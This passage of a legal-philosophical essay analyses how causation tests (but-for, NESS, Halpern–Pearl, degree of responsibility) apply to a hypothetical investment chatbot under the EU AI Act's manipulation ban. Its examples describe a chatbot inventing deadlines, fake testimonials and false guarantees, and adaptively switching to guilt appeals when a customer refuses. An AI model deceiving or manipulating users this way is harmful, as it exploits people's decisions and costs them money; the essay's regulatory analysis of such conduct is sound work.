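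Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, use another invented drug to show how much can't be learned from a trial alone. In the trial, about 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it, so it appears to affect both sexes equally. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% of both groups survive. Combined with the trial results, these figures imply that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

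All this depends on the people in the trial being similar to those in the records. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the conditions "practically implausible" in medicine. They cite a large arthritis trial whose two halves had importantly different patients despite nearly identical protocols. A company that runs its trial on its own customers is more likely to meet these conditions, although an update to the chatbot between the trial and the records could spoil the comparison.

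Dawid and Senn add that it would be better to observe directly what distinguishes the groups. For a chatbot this may be easy, because a customer's hesitation often appears in the transcript. The company could then split the trial by group. On the figures above, 50% of hesitant customers invest with the deadline and 10% without it, so the backward rate for them is at least 80%. Among keen customers, 70% invest with the deadline and 80% without it, so the rate is between 0% and 29%.

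Splitting the trial narrows the range from 25–92% to 33–58% even for an investor whose hesitation nobody recorded. Researchers are still looking for ways to tighten such ranges. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), for example, tightens them using incomplete knowledge of how the relevant causes are connected.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that people confuse two kinds of causal question. One kind is about the effects of causes, such as what will happen if a chatbot uses deadlines. The other is about the causes of effects, such as whether a deadline is why Ana invested.

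Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference through a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They use the case of Juanita as their example. Before she starts taking Lipitor, she can compare her risk of diabetes with and without it, and good data on similar patients can supply both figures. After she has taken it and developed diabetes, both events are known, but it is still uncertain whether the drug caused the diabetes. Answering that requires a counterfactual. The court ruled for Pfizer, holding that the women in the test cases could not establish that Lipitor had caused their own diabetes.

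The distinction helps with a dispute between Dawid and Pearl's side. Dawid and Senn consider it "dangerously misguided" to choose treatments by estimating who would have recovered anyway. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a doctor who withheld the drug from all men, for fear of killing some, would cut their survival rate from 49% to 21%. This is a strong argument about whom to treat, which is a question about the effects of causes. It is not an argument against using the backward rate to explain why Ana invested. Dawid and Musio accept that such questions need counterfactuals.

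A regulator may not have to identify anyone whose decision changed. The trial shows that deadlines changed the decisions of at least 15 in every 100 customers who heard about them, whether or not there was backlash. Since point (a) covers distorting the behaviour of one or more people, the regulator could argue that this result meets the condition about changed decisions. Ana would be in a weaker position if she sued to recover her losses, because she would have to show that she was one of the customers whose decisions changed.

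### Decisions that are partly chance

So far we have assumed that Ana has a Y₀, a definite fact about what she would have done, and that the only problem is finding it out. Dawid and Senn doubt that such facts exist unless the state of the world and the laws of physics settle everything in advance. Ana may have been so evenly torn that a passing mood decided the matter. The chatbot is another source of chance, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

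Suppose every customer has a 60% chance of investing if she hears about the deadline and a 45% chance if she does not. To calculate the backward rate, we have to decide how luck on the actual evening relates to luck on the imagined one.

We could hold Ana's luck fixed. Suppose she draws a random number from 1 to 100 and invests if it is 60 or below with the deadline, or 45 or below without it. Since she did invest, her number was at most 60. She would have stayed out without the deadline only if her number was between 46 and 60, so the backward rate is 15/60, or 25%. Alternatively, she could draw a new number for the imagined evening without the deadline. Her original number is then irrelevant, and the probability that she would have stayed out is 55%.

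We couldn't learn from any trial which of these models is right, because both predict that 60% of customers invest with the deadline and 45% without it. Dawid and Musio allow for models of either sort, and describe the choice of what to hold fixed as "a matter of imagination rather than science". If each customer would have drawn a new random number without the deadline, the no-backlash assumption also fails, even though the deadline makes every customer more likely to invest. This is because some customers who didn't invest after hearing about the deadline would have drawn a number that led them to invest without it.

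Using the same number or a new one hardly matters if a customer was very unlikely to invest without the deadline. In the easy version of the story, Ana had just typed that she would leave her money where it was. If her chance of investing without the deadline was then 2%, the backward rate is about 97% with the same number and 98% with a new one.

If she was torn, and the only fact about what she would have done is a 45% chance of investing, then "she would not have invested" may be neither true nor false, and no further evidence could settle it. A court could instead ask whether the deadline made her more likely to invest, which it did. But point (a) requires a decision she would not otherwise have taken, so showing that the deadline made the decision more likely is not enough.

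## Decisions with more than one sufficient cause

The but-for test can give the wrong answer even when no evidence is missing. Suppose the friend's recommendation and the invented deadline both persuaded Ana to invest, and each would have been enough without the other. The test counts neither as a cause, because she would still have invested if only one of them had been removed.

### Duplication

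In the simplest cases of overdetermination, two causes take effect together and either would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a judgment about insurance in the Covid-19 pandemic, gives the example of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him instantly, so each hunter can truthfully say that the hiker would have died anyway. The judges thought it plainly contrary to common sense to say that neither shot caused his death.

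Suppose Ana's friend never mentioned the fund, and she instead asks two chatbots run by unconnected companies. One invents the midnight deadline, and the other tells her, falsely, that the state guarantees investors' money. Either lie would have been enough to make her invest. If the first company had complied with the law by running an honest chatbot, Ana would still have heard about the guarantee and invested. If only the second company had done so, she would still have invested because of the deadline. Neither lie therefore changed her decision, although she would have kept her money in the bank if both companies had told the truth. Under the but-for test, neither company is in breach, even though either would have been if it alone had lied.

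The difficulty disappears if a single chatbot tells both lies, because the baseline leaves out every manipulative technique. Without either lie, Ana stays out of the fund. Point (a) supports this reading by referring to "techniques" in the plural. Duplication therefore matters to the ban mainly when the other sufficient cause comes from someone else or is lawful, like the recommendation from Ana's friend.

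### Accumulation

Sometimes an outcome requires several causes acting together, and more are present than needed. In an example that the Supreme Court adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient. Stapleton also imagines company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when only a majority was needed. Each director can point out that the motion would have passed without his vote.

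Persuasion often works by accumulation. Suppose the chatbot sends Ana 20 small encouragements over a month, and any 14 of them would have been enough to make her invest. Fifteen are accurate and five are invented testimonials from happy investors. If we remove the testimonials, 15 encouragements remain and she still invests, so the company avoids a breach. If it had sent only 12 accurate messages with the same five testimonials, removing the testimonials would have left too few, and the company would have been in breach. The only difference between the two cases is the number of accurate messages.

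This may be less strange than it looks. In the first version, Ana had enough honest encouragement to invest without the testimonials, so the company could say they were merely extra. But it could say the same about any five of the 20 messages, including five accurate ones.

### Preemption and the chatbot's next attempt

In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and a backup never takes effect. Suppose one person puts a slow poison in a traveller's tea, and another stabs him to death before the poison can work. The stabbing killed him, but he would have died from the poison anyway, so the stabbing doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test either.

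Courts can often avoid this result by considering when the harm happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some cases hold that a cause must accelerate its effect, and the stabbing did make the death happen sooner. Timing helps less in Ana's case. Suppose the deadline persuades her at nine o'clock. Without it, the chatbot would have made her feel guilty about neglecting her family's future, and that would have persuaded her at ten past. Dying sooner is worse, but deciding ten minutes sooner makes no difference to Ana's loss, so her decision is the same either way.

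Unlike a billboard, a chatbot can read a person's reply before it writes its next message, so it can switch to a backup when one appeal fails. If a company has trained or instructed its chatbot to win customers, the chatbot can use a customer's refusal to decide what to try next. For example, if she says that she never rushes, it drops the deadline and talks about her children. If she then says that she has no children, it tells her what other people her age are doing. Nobody has to plan these backups, because any system that keeps pursuing a goal after a setback will produce them.

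Suppose the deadline has persuaded a group of customers to invest. Without it, the chatbot would have tried other appeals, each of which would have persuaded 40% of the customers who had resisted the earlier ones. With one such backup, 40% of the group would have invested anyway, so the deadline made the difference for 60%. That share falls to 22% with three backups and to under 1% with ten. A test that removes one lie at a time therefore makes a chatbot look less responsible the more persistent it is. In practice, the 40% rate would not hold for long, because real customers get annoyed and leave.

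Removing every manipulative technique at once eliminates the manipulative backups but leaves the honest ones in place. If two of the three backups are accurate arguments, 64% of the group would still have invested.

Backups are also harder to identify here than in the murder case, where the poison is already in the cup. A language model composes each message only when needed, so the guilt appeal may never have existed. Reruns would show what the chatbot tends to try instead, but not how Ana would have responded.

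### Frankfurt's standby intervener

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used an example with a backup to challenge many philosophers' assumption that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In the example, Jones is making a decision, and Black wants him to decide a certain way. Black can make him do so but prefers to stay hidden, so he will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides as Black wanted, for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

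A chatbot can be a backup cause in much the same way. Suppose Ana reads the accurate figures, thinks them over and decides to invest before the chatbot has any reason to invent a deadline. Nobody manipulated her, and she invested for her own reasons. Suppose also that without those reasons she would have hesitated, the chatbot would have invented the deadline, and she would have invested because of it. The but-for test then implies that Ana's own reasons did not cause her decision.

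Hardly anyone would accept that. But if her reasons caused her decision even though a lie would have produced it without them, then a lie can cause her decision even though good reasons would have produced it without the lie. A company that says "she would have talked herself into it anyway" is describing what would have happened without the lie. It has not shown that the lie played no part in her actual decision.

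Critics of Frankfurt, including Robert Kane and David Widerker, object that Black needs a reliable sign of what Jones is about to decide, and that such a sign exists only if something has already determined his decision. A chatbot is a much weaker intervener than Black, because it sees only what Ana types and its deadline may not work. The comparison still holds, though, because if the deadline would have worked nine times in ten, the but-for test implies that Ana's own reasons probably made no difference.

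### What courts do with these cases

Courts in the English-speaking world often depart from the but-for test when several causes are present. The table follows the survey of tort and criminal law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Pattern | Result of the but-for test | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Several causes, all of them necessary | All pass | Each wrongdoer, in full |
| Two wrongdoers, either of whom was enough | Neither passes | Both |
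| A wrongdoer and a natural event, either of which was enough | Neither passes | The wrongdoer, almost always |
| Three causes, any two of which were enough | None passes | Each wrongdoer |
| One cause that was enough and a minor one that was not | Only the major one passes | The major wrongdoer always, the minor one sometimes |
| One cause that takes effect and a backup that never does | Neither passes | Only the wrongdoer whose act took effect |

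Ana's friend is neither a wrongdoer nor a natural event, but the friend's innocence probably wouldn't help the company, since a man who starts a fire is almost always liable even when a natural fire would also have burned the house down. The law is least settled on minor causes. In the survey's example, one attacker stabs a victim fatally while another gives him a lesser wound, and courts disagree about the second attacker. A chatbot that adds some flattery to a lie that would have been enough on its own is in a similar position to the second attacker.

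Courts are more lenient about failures to act. Suppose the chatbot fails to tell Ana to read the fund's risk warning, and the fund has failed to publish one. Either failure is enough to keep her uninformed. In such cases, courts mostly hold neither party liable, even when both had a duty to act. A company that misleads people by omission might therefore escape liability more easily than one that lies to them.

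When a harm has more than one sufficient cause, American courts have sometimes asked whether an act was a "substantial factor" in it. The encyclopedia criticises this test as vague and circular, since it mainly lets judges follow their intuitions. The NESS test is meant to be more definite. It looks for a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

### A government decision with many causes

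Most of these examples end in a death or a fire, but the insurance case ended in a decision. In March 2020 the UK government closed businesses and told people to stay at home because of Covid-19. Many businesses had insurance against losses caused by an infectious disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles, but insurers refused to pay. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, brought a test case against eight insurers over 21 sample policies. The outcome could have affected some 370,000 policyholders.

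The UK Supreme Court began by reading these clauses narrowly. It held that each person's illness was a separate event and that the policies covered only the effects of illness inside the circle. This seemed to decide the case for the insurers. The government had reacted to information about the whole country, so it would probably have imposed the same restrictions even if one circle had been free of the disease. About 20 such circles would roughly cover England, and the insurers could make the same argument about each one.

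The insurers' main argument was that X cannot cause Y if Y would have happened without X. The court accepted that this is true in the vast majority of situations, in law and in ordinary life. It thought the but-for test's worst fault was that it lets in too many causes. But it used the examples of the hunters and the bus to show that the test also excludes some causes. It agreed with the lower court that "all the cases were equal causes of the imposition of national measures". A business therefore had to prove only that the government was responding to cases of Covid-19 that included at least one inside its circle.

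One insurer, QBE, argued that even if the but-for test did not apply, the court should weigh the cases inside the circle against those outside, which would nearly always dominate. The court asked what share would be enough, whether half, 40% or 30%, and found nothing in the policies to settle it. The result would also have depended on how many people fell ill elsewhere. Anyone trying to work out what share of Ana's decision came from the deadline would have the same trouble.

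The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), describes an earlier dispute over a New Orleans hotel. A hurricane had damaged both the hotel and the city around it, and the insurer argued that it did not have to pay for losses that the damage to the city would have caused anyway. George Leggatt accepted this argument as an arbitrator, and Nicholas Hamblen accepted it as the judge on appeal. Both were Supreme Court judges by 2021, when they wrote the main judgment declaring the earlier decision wrong.

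Much like Ana, the government made one decision in response to many pieces of information, and no single piece was necessary. The judgment shows that a court can identify a cause of a decision without finding that the decision would otherwise have been different.

But the court tied this closely to insurance. It was deciding what risks the insurers had agreed to cover, and it noted that questions of fault don't arise under an insurance policy. The legal scholar Richard Wright has argued that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood is, as a matter of fact, one of its causes, and that responsibility is a separate matter. The court disagreed that causation is purely factual, and held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on the context. The policies also used loose phrases such as "following" and "arising from", while point (a) requires a decision that people "would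 not have otherwise taken". The judgment, which does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, might support a broad reading of the word "cause" in the ban, but it gives no reason to ignore the words that follow.

Later British cases differ on how strictly to apply the but-for test. In *Davies (Respondent) v Bridgend County Borough Council (Appellant)* (2024), Lord Stephens applied it to a claim about Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, and treated the hunters and similar cases as exceptions. Level 27 Chambers' *beyond but for once more* summarises an article by Benjamin Teng and Hannah Williams, who see the insurance judgment and a 2024 appeal as moving the law of obligations beyond a strict but-for test.

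The Supreme Court considered the but-for test again in April 2026, when businesses tried to use it against their insurers. The government had paid most of the wages of staff whom businesses sent home, and the insurers wanted to deduct this money from what they owed. The businesses replied that they would have received the money even if nobody nearby had fallen ill. In *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe*, Hamblen, Leggatt and Burrows (2026) pointed out that the businesses had cover only because the court had rejected the same reasoning in 2021.

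They also accepted, as a limit, that if a hotel would have stayed closed throughout the pandemic for renovation, the renovation alone caused its loss of revenue. Ana would be in a similar position if she had completed the transfer before the chatbot mentioned a deadline. The friend's recommendation is different because it and the deadline both influenced her decision.

### Causes that manipulate nobody

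The but-for test can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the chatbot tells Ana, accurately, that the fund's manager used to run a large pension scheme. This makes her curious, so she spends the weekend reading the fund's documents and some critical reviews, works out how much she could afford to lose, and invests. Without the remark she would have forgotten about the fund, so the remark is a but-for cause of her investment, but like the accurate return figures, it falls outside the ban.

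The case is harder if the remark is a lie. Suppose Ana hears about the midnight deadline and doesn't believe it. She lets midnight pass, finds the fund still open, and is now interested enough to do the same weekend of research. She invests on Monday. The false deadline was a manipulative technique, and without it she would have kept her money in the bank. But it did not impair her ability to decide and, if anything, made her more careful.

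A railway case in the encyclopedia has the same structure. A railway company wrongfully delayed a train, which was later hit by a flood. The train would have been safe without the delay, but delaying trains does not make floods more likely. Courts usually refuse liability when an act did not make the harm more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it. That rule would not help with Ana, since invented deadlines do make people more likely to invest. The company in her case is cleared because of how the deadline affected her. The but-for test ignores how an act leads to a result, but the word "thereby" in point (a) makes it relevant.

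The same problem affects trials. If a deadline raises the investment rate by 15 percentage points, some of the extra investors may have been suspicious, done their research and liked what they found. These investors were not manipulated, even though the deadline changed their decisions.

### Defences of the but-for test

Some lawyers would still keep the test. The Australian judge James Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, argued that an event is a cause only if it was necessary for the outcome. On this view, neither hunter caused the hiker's death, and a court needs a different reason to hold them liable. This keeps the concept simple and fits the wording of point (a) better than the rival views do. But point (a) provides no other ground of liability for cases that fail the test, so an authority that followed Edelman would have to clear both of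 Ana's lying chatbots.

A more practical defence of the but-for test is that these cases are rare. Two hunters seldom shoot the same hiker, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the test nearly always works. This defence is much weaker for conversational AI. A chatbot that adapts to refusals produces backup tactics whenever it is pursuing a goal and the customer is reluctant. Duplication may also be common, because people who doubt one chatbot can easily ask another. If both run on the same model, they may well repeat the same false claim.

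The strongest defence is that if a lie made no difference, nobody lost anything by it. The knotweed case shows why this is appealing. The plant had spread into Marc Davies's garden well before 2004, but the council was at fault only from 2013. His house had already lost £4,900 in value by then, so he received no damages. Stephens compared this with the case of a man with arsenic poisoning whom a hospital failed to treat promptly. His widow's claim failed because prompt treatment would not have saved him.

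Both claims involved damage that already existed or was under way, whereas Ana had decided nothing when the deadline appeared. Still, if her friend's recommendation would have led her to put the same sum in the same fund, she is no poorer than she would have been with an honest chatbot, and her claim for compensation looks weak. Some legal writers would accept that the deadline was a cause and still deny her compensation for this reason. That seems better than denying that the deadline influenced her at all.

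The defence fails when the backup is another lie, since Ana is then worse off than she would have been if everyone had obeyed the law. It is also a poor guide for a regulator, who has to deter companies from lying as well as compensate the people they harm. Suppose all customers consult both lying chatbots, and 60% invest if they hear either lie or both, compared with 45% if they hear neither. Each company could run a careful trial of its own lie while the other kept lying. It would find that 60% of customers invest with or without its lie, and could report that the lie had no effect. Only an experiment that removed both lies at once would show the 15-point difference.

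## The NESS test and causal models of a decision

When two unconnected chatbots each tell Ana a lie that would have been enough to make her invest, the but-for test clears both companies, but the NESS test does not. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) defends it as a complete test of whether one thing contributed to another. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

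The false deadline, Ana's savings and her interest in the fund form one sufficient set. The savings and the interest are not enough without the deadline, so the deadline is a cause. The false guarantee is a cause for the same reason, as part of another set. The but-for test counts a lie as a cause only if it was necessary given everything else that happened, including the other lie, while the NESS test lets us leave the other lie out.

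### From Hume to Wright

Wright traces the idea back to David Hume, who argued that nobody perceives a causal force directly, and that we judge one event to have caused another because we believe that events of the first kind regularly lead to events of the second. John Stuart Mill added that several different sets of conditions can each be enough for the same result. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a legal test on these ideas in 1959. In 1965, J.L. Mackie proposed the closely related INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

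Wright gave the test its present name and removed several limits that Hart and Honoré had placed on it. Hart and Honoré seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the other candidate causes. That assumption excludes cases like *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which 26 mill owners each released a trivial amount of sewage into a creek and the combined stench ruined a neighbour's property. If it took 20 discharges to cause the harm, say, then each discharge was a necessary part of a sufficient set of 20, so all 26 owners contributed.

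The same reasoning applies to the chatbot that sends Ana 20 encouragements when any 14 would be enough. Each invented testimonial completes a set of 14, whether the chatbot sent 15 accurate messages or only 12. The but-for test gave different results in those two cases.

A more important limit here is that Hart and Honoré did not apply their test to people's reasons for acting. So two of the people who did most to develop the test would not have used it on Ana's decision. Honoré continued to defend the restriction, but Wright rejects it.

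### Ana's reasons as weights

Suppose each of Ana's reasons has a weight, and she invests if the total is 6 or more. The return figures have a weight of 4, and the deadline and her friend's recommendation have a weight of 3 each, for a total of 10. Removing only the figures leaves 6, and removing only the deadline or only the recommendation leaves 7. She would still invest in each case, so none of the reasons passes the but-for test.

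All three pass the NESS test, because any two of them are enough and no single one is. The deadline and the figures add up to 7, for example, while the figures alone come to 4. An authority could therefore say that the deadline was a cause of Ana's investment, but not that she took a decision she "would not have otherwise taken", since she would have invested without the deadline.

Suppose the chatbot also compliments Ana on her sharp questions, and that the compliment has a weight of 1. To be a NESS element, it has to raise the total weight of some set of other reasons from below 6 to at least 6, so those reasons must add up to exactly 5. No combination of the other weights, 4, 3 and 3, adds up to 5, so the compliment is not a cause. If it has a weight of 2, it is a cause, because together with the figures, which have a weight of 4, it reaches 6.

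Nobody can observe whether a compliment weighs 1 or 2. Even if we knew that it weighed 1, we would also need to know exactly how much persuasion Ana required. If she invests only when the weights total at least 7, the deadline and the recommendation total only 6, and the compliment is a cause after all. The result for the deadline depends less on its exact weight. With the original threshold of 6, and the other two reasons weighted as given, the deadline is a cause at any weight of 2 or more.

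The compliment might count even at a weight of 1, because Wright lets us use part of a larger contribution. In one of his examples, an injury requires 15 discharges, and one polluter makes 15 and another makes 11. The second polluter also contributed, because its 11 discharges and four of the first polluter's make 15. If reasons can be split like this, the compliment's 1, the deadline's 3 and 2 of the figures' 4 add up to 6.

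*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) suggests that whether to split a contribution should depend on what the polluter could have done. We should treat the effluent as one block if a switch releases either all of it or none, but we can consider smaller amounts if there is a valve. The chatbot could have shown Ana three years of returns instead of ten, so there is some case for splitting the figures, but it's harder to see how to split the deadline.

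### What "sufficient" means

Critics of the NESS test complain that it leaves "sufficient" unclear, especially in cases of preemption. Suppose the deadline persuades Ana at nine o'clock, and at ten past nine another company emails her a false guarantee that would have persuaded her if the deadline had not. Were the email and her susceptibility to it sufficient for her to invest that evening?

Wright would say no. He discusses a house that burns down before a second fire arrives. A fire can destroy a house only if it arrives while the house is still standing, and the second fire came too late. Similarly, the email could persuade Ana only if she read it before she decided.

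Fumerton and Kress (2001) argue in *Causation and the Law* that Wright can't give this answer if "sufficient" means that the laws of nature guarantee the result. They use one of Wright's examples, in which a collapsed bridge blocks a ship and a second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Wright says that only the first collapse caused the delay. But the ship was below both bridges and had no other route, so the second collapse also guaranteed that it would not arrive on time. On this meaning of "sufficient", a falling barometer can also count as a cause of the storm that follows it.

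Halpern (2008) raises a similar objection in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. A woman drinks poisoned tea, and someone shoots her dead before the poison works. Halpern argues that the poison and the drinking are sufficient for her death, because she ends up dead whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect. He also asks where the list of conditions should end, and whether it should include her lack of immunity or the fact that nobody gave her an antidote.

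Wright replies that he means causal sufficiency, which requires every condition of a causal law to be met on the occasion in question, where the law runs only from cause to effect. This excludes the second bridge. But Fumerton and Kress think it comes close to "defining causation as causation".

The circularity is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain causation in simpler terms. I doubt it would trouble a court much, since a judge doesn't need a theory of causation to find out whether Ana had opened the email before she made the transfer.

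Fumerton and Kress's other main objection is a bigger problem for a case about a chatbot. They imagine someone planting a bomb in a house, set to go off when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years but happens to decay after five minutes. Planting the bomb was not part of any set of conditions that guaranteed the explosion, so it fails the NESS test, although it passes the but-for test. If a neighbour has also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off a little later, planting the first bomb fails both tests, even though the first bomb destroyed the house.

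The chatbot's replies and Ana's choice may both have depended partly on chance, so perhaps nothing that happened that evening was strictly sufficient for her to invest.

They also point out that an enormous number of conditions count as causes under the test. A set of conditions that guarantees Ana's investment has to include her sister not ringing to warn her and no journalist exposing the fund that afternoon. This matters less under Article 5(1)(a), because most of these conditions have nothing to do with a manipulative technique.

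### Structural causal models

Computer scientists have tried to make all this precise with structural causal models, a framework associated with Judea Pearl. A model consists of variables and equations that show how some of them depend on others. Let *F*, *D* and *R* be 1 if Ana has the figures, the deadline and the recommendation, and 0 if she doesn't. Let *I* be 1 if she invests. Then

*I* = 1 if 4*F* + 3*D* + 3*R* ≥ 6, and *I* = 0 otherwise.

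The equation works in one direction only. If we set *D* to 0, we have to recalculate *I*. But if we set *I* to 0, perhaps because Ana's bank blocks the transfer, *D* stays at 1, because she has still heard about the deadline. Setting a variable by hand is called an intervention, and it leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. The but-for test is the simplest use of an intervention. We set *D* to 0, leave *F* and *R* at 1, and check whether *I* changes, which it doesn't.

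Halpern used such models to define his own version of the NESS test. A set of facts is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the outcome whatever the background conditions are. It is *strongly* sufficient if it still guarantees the outcome when we add any other facts that were actually true. If the model includes a variable for whether the poison killed the woman, the poisoned tea is not strongly sufficient for her death, because her death is no longer guaranteed once we add the fact that the poison did not kill her. A cause is a necessary element of a strongly sufficient set. The figures and the deadline form such a set, but the figures alone do not, so the deadline is a cause of Ana's investment.

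Requiring a guarantee against every background can leave an outcome with no cause. Halpern gives the example of an election that officials would cancel in bad weather. No set of votes guarantees a winner in every kind of weather, so under this requirement the winner's victory has no cause, even on a sunny day. Similarly, Ana's investment would have no cause if her bank's website might have crashed. Halpern's solution is to consider only some backgrounds, which somebody has to choose.

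Halpern and Pearl's better-known definition starts from the but-for test instead. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) sets out the modified version that Halpern published in 2015. In this version, we may hold any other variables at their actual values while we change the candidate cause, which can consist of several variables. If the outcome changes, and changing only part of the candidate would not have been enough, the candidate is a cause. Changing the deadline alone does not stop Ana from investing, but removing both the deadline and the recommendation leaves only 4, so together they are a cause. The deadline is therefore part of a cause, and so are the other two reasons.

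*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) combines the two approaches. A direct NESS cause belongs to a set of actual values that, under the outcome's equation, guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Without the cause, the rest of the set would not guarantee it. An indirect NESS cause is linked to the outcome by a chain of direct causes. Beckers also requires that at least one alternative to the cause would not produce the same outcome by the same route. The deadline meets this condition because its absence would do nothing to make Ana invest.

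If we treat each reason as a single block, these definitions agree that the compliment is not a cause at a weight of 1 but is a cause at a weight of 2, or part of one under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. We still need to know the weights to apply these more precise definitions.

The modified definition can also make the status of a lie depend on what somebody else might have done. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows this with two poisoners, one of whom gives a lethal dose and the other half a lethal dose. In Ana's case, suppose she has seen no figures, her friend's glowing recommendation weighs 6 and the deadline weighs 3. If the friend might have said nothing, the recommendation is a cause by itself and the deadline plays no part. But if the friend would at least have given a lukewarm recommendation weighing 3, Ana stays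 out only when we change both the recommendation and the deadline, so the deadline becomes part of a cause. The actual events are the same in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for the difference and would rather count anything that contributes as a cause.

### One lie instead of another

The definitions come apart when the chatbot has a backup. Suppose it uses the guilt appeal exactly when it does not use the deadline, and either would persuade Ana. If *G* stands for the guilt appeal,

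*G* = 1 − *D*, and *I* = 1 if *D* = 1 or *G* = 1.

Beckers uses the same equations for a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the table, "plain NESS" means Beckers's version of Wright's test, without the added counterfactual condition.

| Definition | Chatbot uses the deadline: is the deadline a cause? | Chatbot uses guilt instead: is the guilt appeal a cause? | Chatbot uses guilt instead: is the *absence* of the deadline a cause? |
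|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | Yes | No |
| Plain NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern's NESS | Yes | No | No |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | No |

The "yes" for plain NESS in the last column is hard to accept. Not using the deadline led to the guilt appeal, which led to the investment, so by the chain rule, the chatbot caused Ana to invest by not using the deadline. Counterfactual NESS avoids this conclusion because using the deadline would have led to the same investment in fewer steps.

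Halpern's version fails to count the guilt appeal as a cause in the middle column. One of the two lies always reaches Ana in this model, so she invests whatever the background is, and the guilt appeal isn't needed to guarantee that she does. But if we block the guilt appeal and leave the deadline out, she keeps her money in the bank, which makes the guilt appeal a but-for cause. Beckers regards this failure as proof that Halpern's version doesn't capture Wright's test.

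The last two definitions give the answers most people would want. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, we hold the guilt appeal at its actual value of 0 and remove the deadline, and Ana does not invest. Under Counterfactual NESS, the deadline counts as a cause because its absence would have led to the investment by a different route, through guilt.

Lee and Bareinboim would still dispute the first column. They compare preemption with a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, so that a light comes on either way. Most people would say that the switch changes the current's route but does not cause the light to come on. The simplest equations for the switch are the same as those for our two lies, and under their definition neither the switch nor the deadline is a cause.

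The deadline becomes a cause again if we add separate variables to the model for whether the deadline persuaded Ana and whether the chatbot was prepared to keep trying. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that the difference between preemption and switching depends on how we model a case, and that no definition can settle it. The company's expert and the authority's expert could therefore draw two accurate models of the same conversation and disagree about whether the lie was a cause.

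Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model describes the world better. In Ana's case the detailed model seems better, since it shows that the deadline worked on her and the guilt appeal did not. The switch would describe her case better if her bank had merely sent her to its app rather than its website, and both had the same button for investing.

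### Degree of responsibility

So far a reason either is a cause or isn't, and a compliment that only just qualifies has the same status as the return figures. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to grade causes in 2004. As Halpern explains it, the degree of responsibility of A for B is

1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before B depended on A in the but-for sense. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and the degree is 1. If she wins 11–0, five other votes have to change first, and the degree is 1/6.

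The deadline has a degree of 1/2, because if we remove the friend's recommendation, Ana invests with the deadline but not without it. The other two main reasons also get 1/2. A compliment with a weight of 2 is decisive only if we remove both the deadline and the recommendation, so it gets 1/3. With a weight of 1, it gets 0.

The degree depends on whether we count the testimonials separately or together. In the earlier example, five of the 20 encouragements are invented testimonials, and any 14 encouragements are enough. Counted separately, each testimonial has a degree of 1/7, because it becomes decisive only after we remove six other messages. If we treat the testimonials as one technique that the chatbot either uses or doesn't, we need to remove only two accurate messages, and the degree is 1/3. Counting them together fits the ban better, because complying with the ban means leaving out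 all five.

Halpern admits that the formula is naive. It counts changes and ignores their size, so someone with a single vote can have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 alongside someone who controls 1,000 votes and can divide them. The alternatives he mentions include weighting the variables and counting how many different changes would make a vote decisive. He cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in rough agreement with the formula, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many ways someone's contribution could be made decisive.

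Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knew or, in some uses, should have known. This is helpful because the company had no idea that Ana had a friend who liked the fund. Suppose one customer in five has such a friend and they all weigh their reasons as Ana does. For the other four the deadline is decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1, and for the fifth it is 1/2. The company's degree of blame for using the deadline is then

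0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9,

and unlike the but-for result, it is the same for every customer whose friends the company knows nothing about. Point (a) has no place for a degree of blame, but an authority could consider one when it sets a fine.

### Do decisions follow generalisations?

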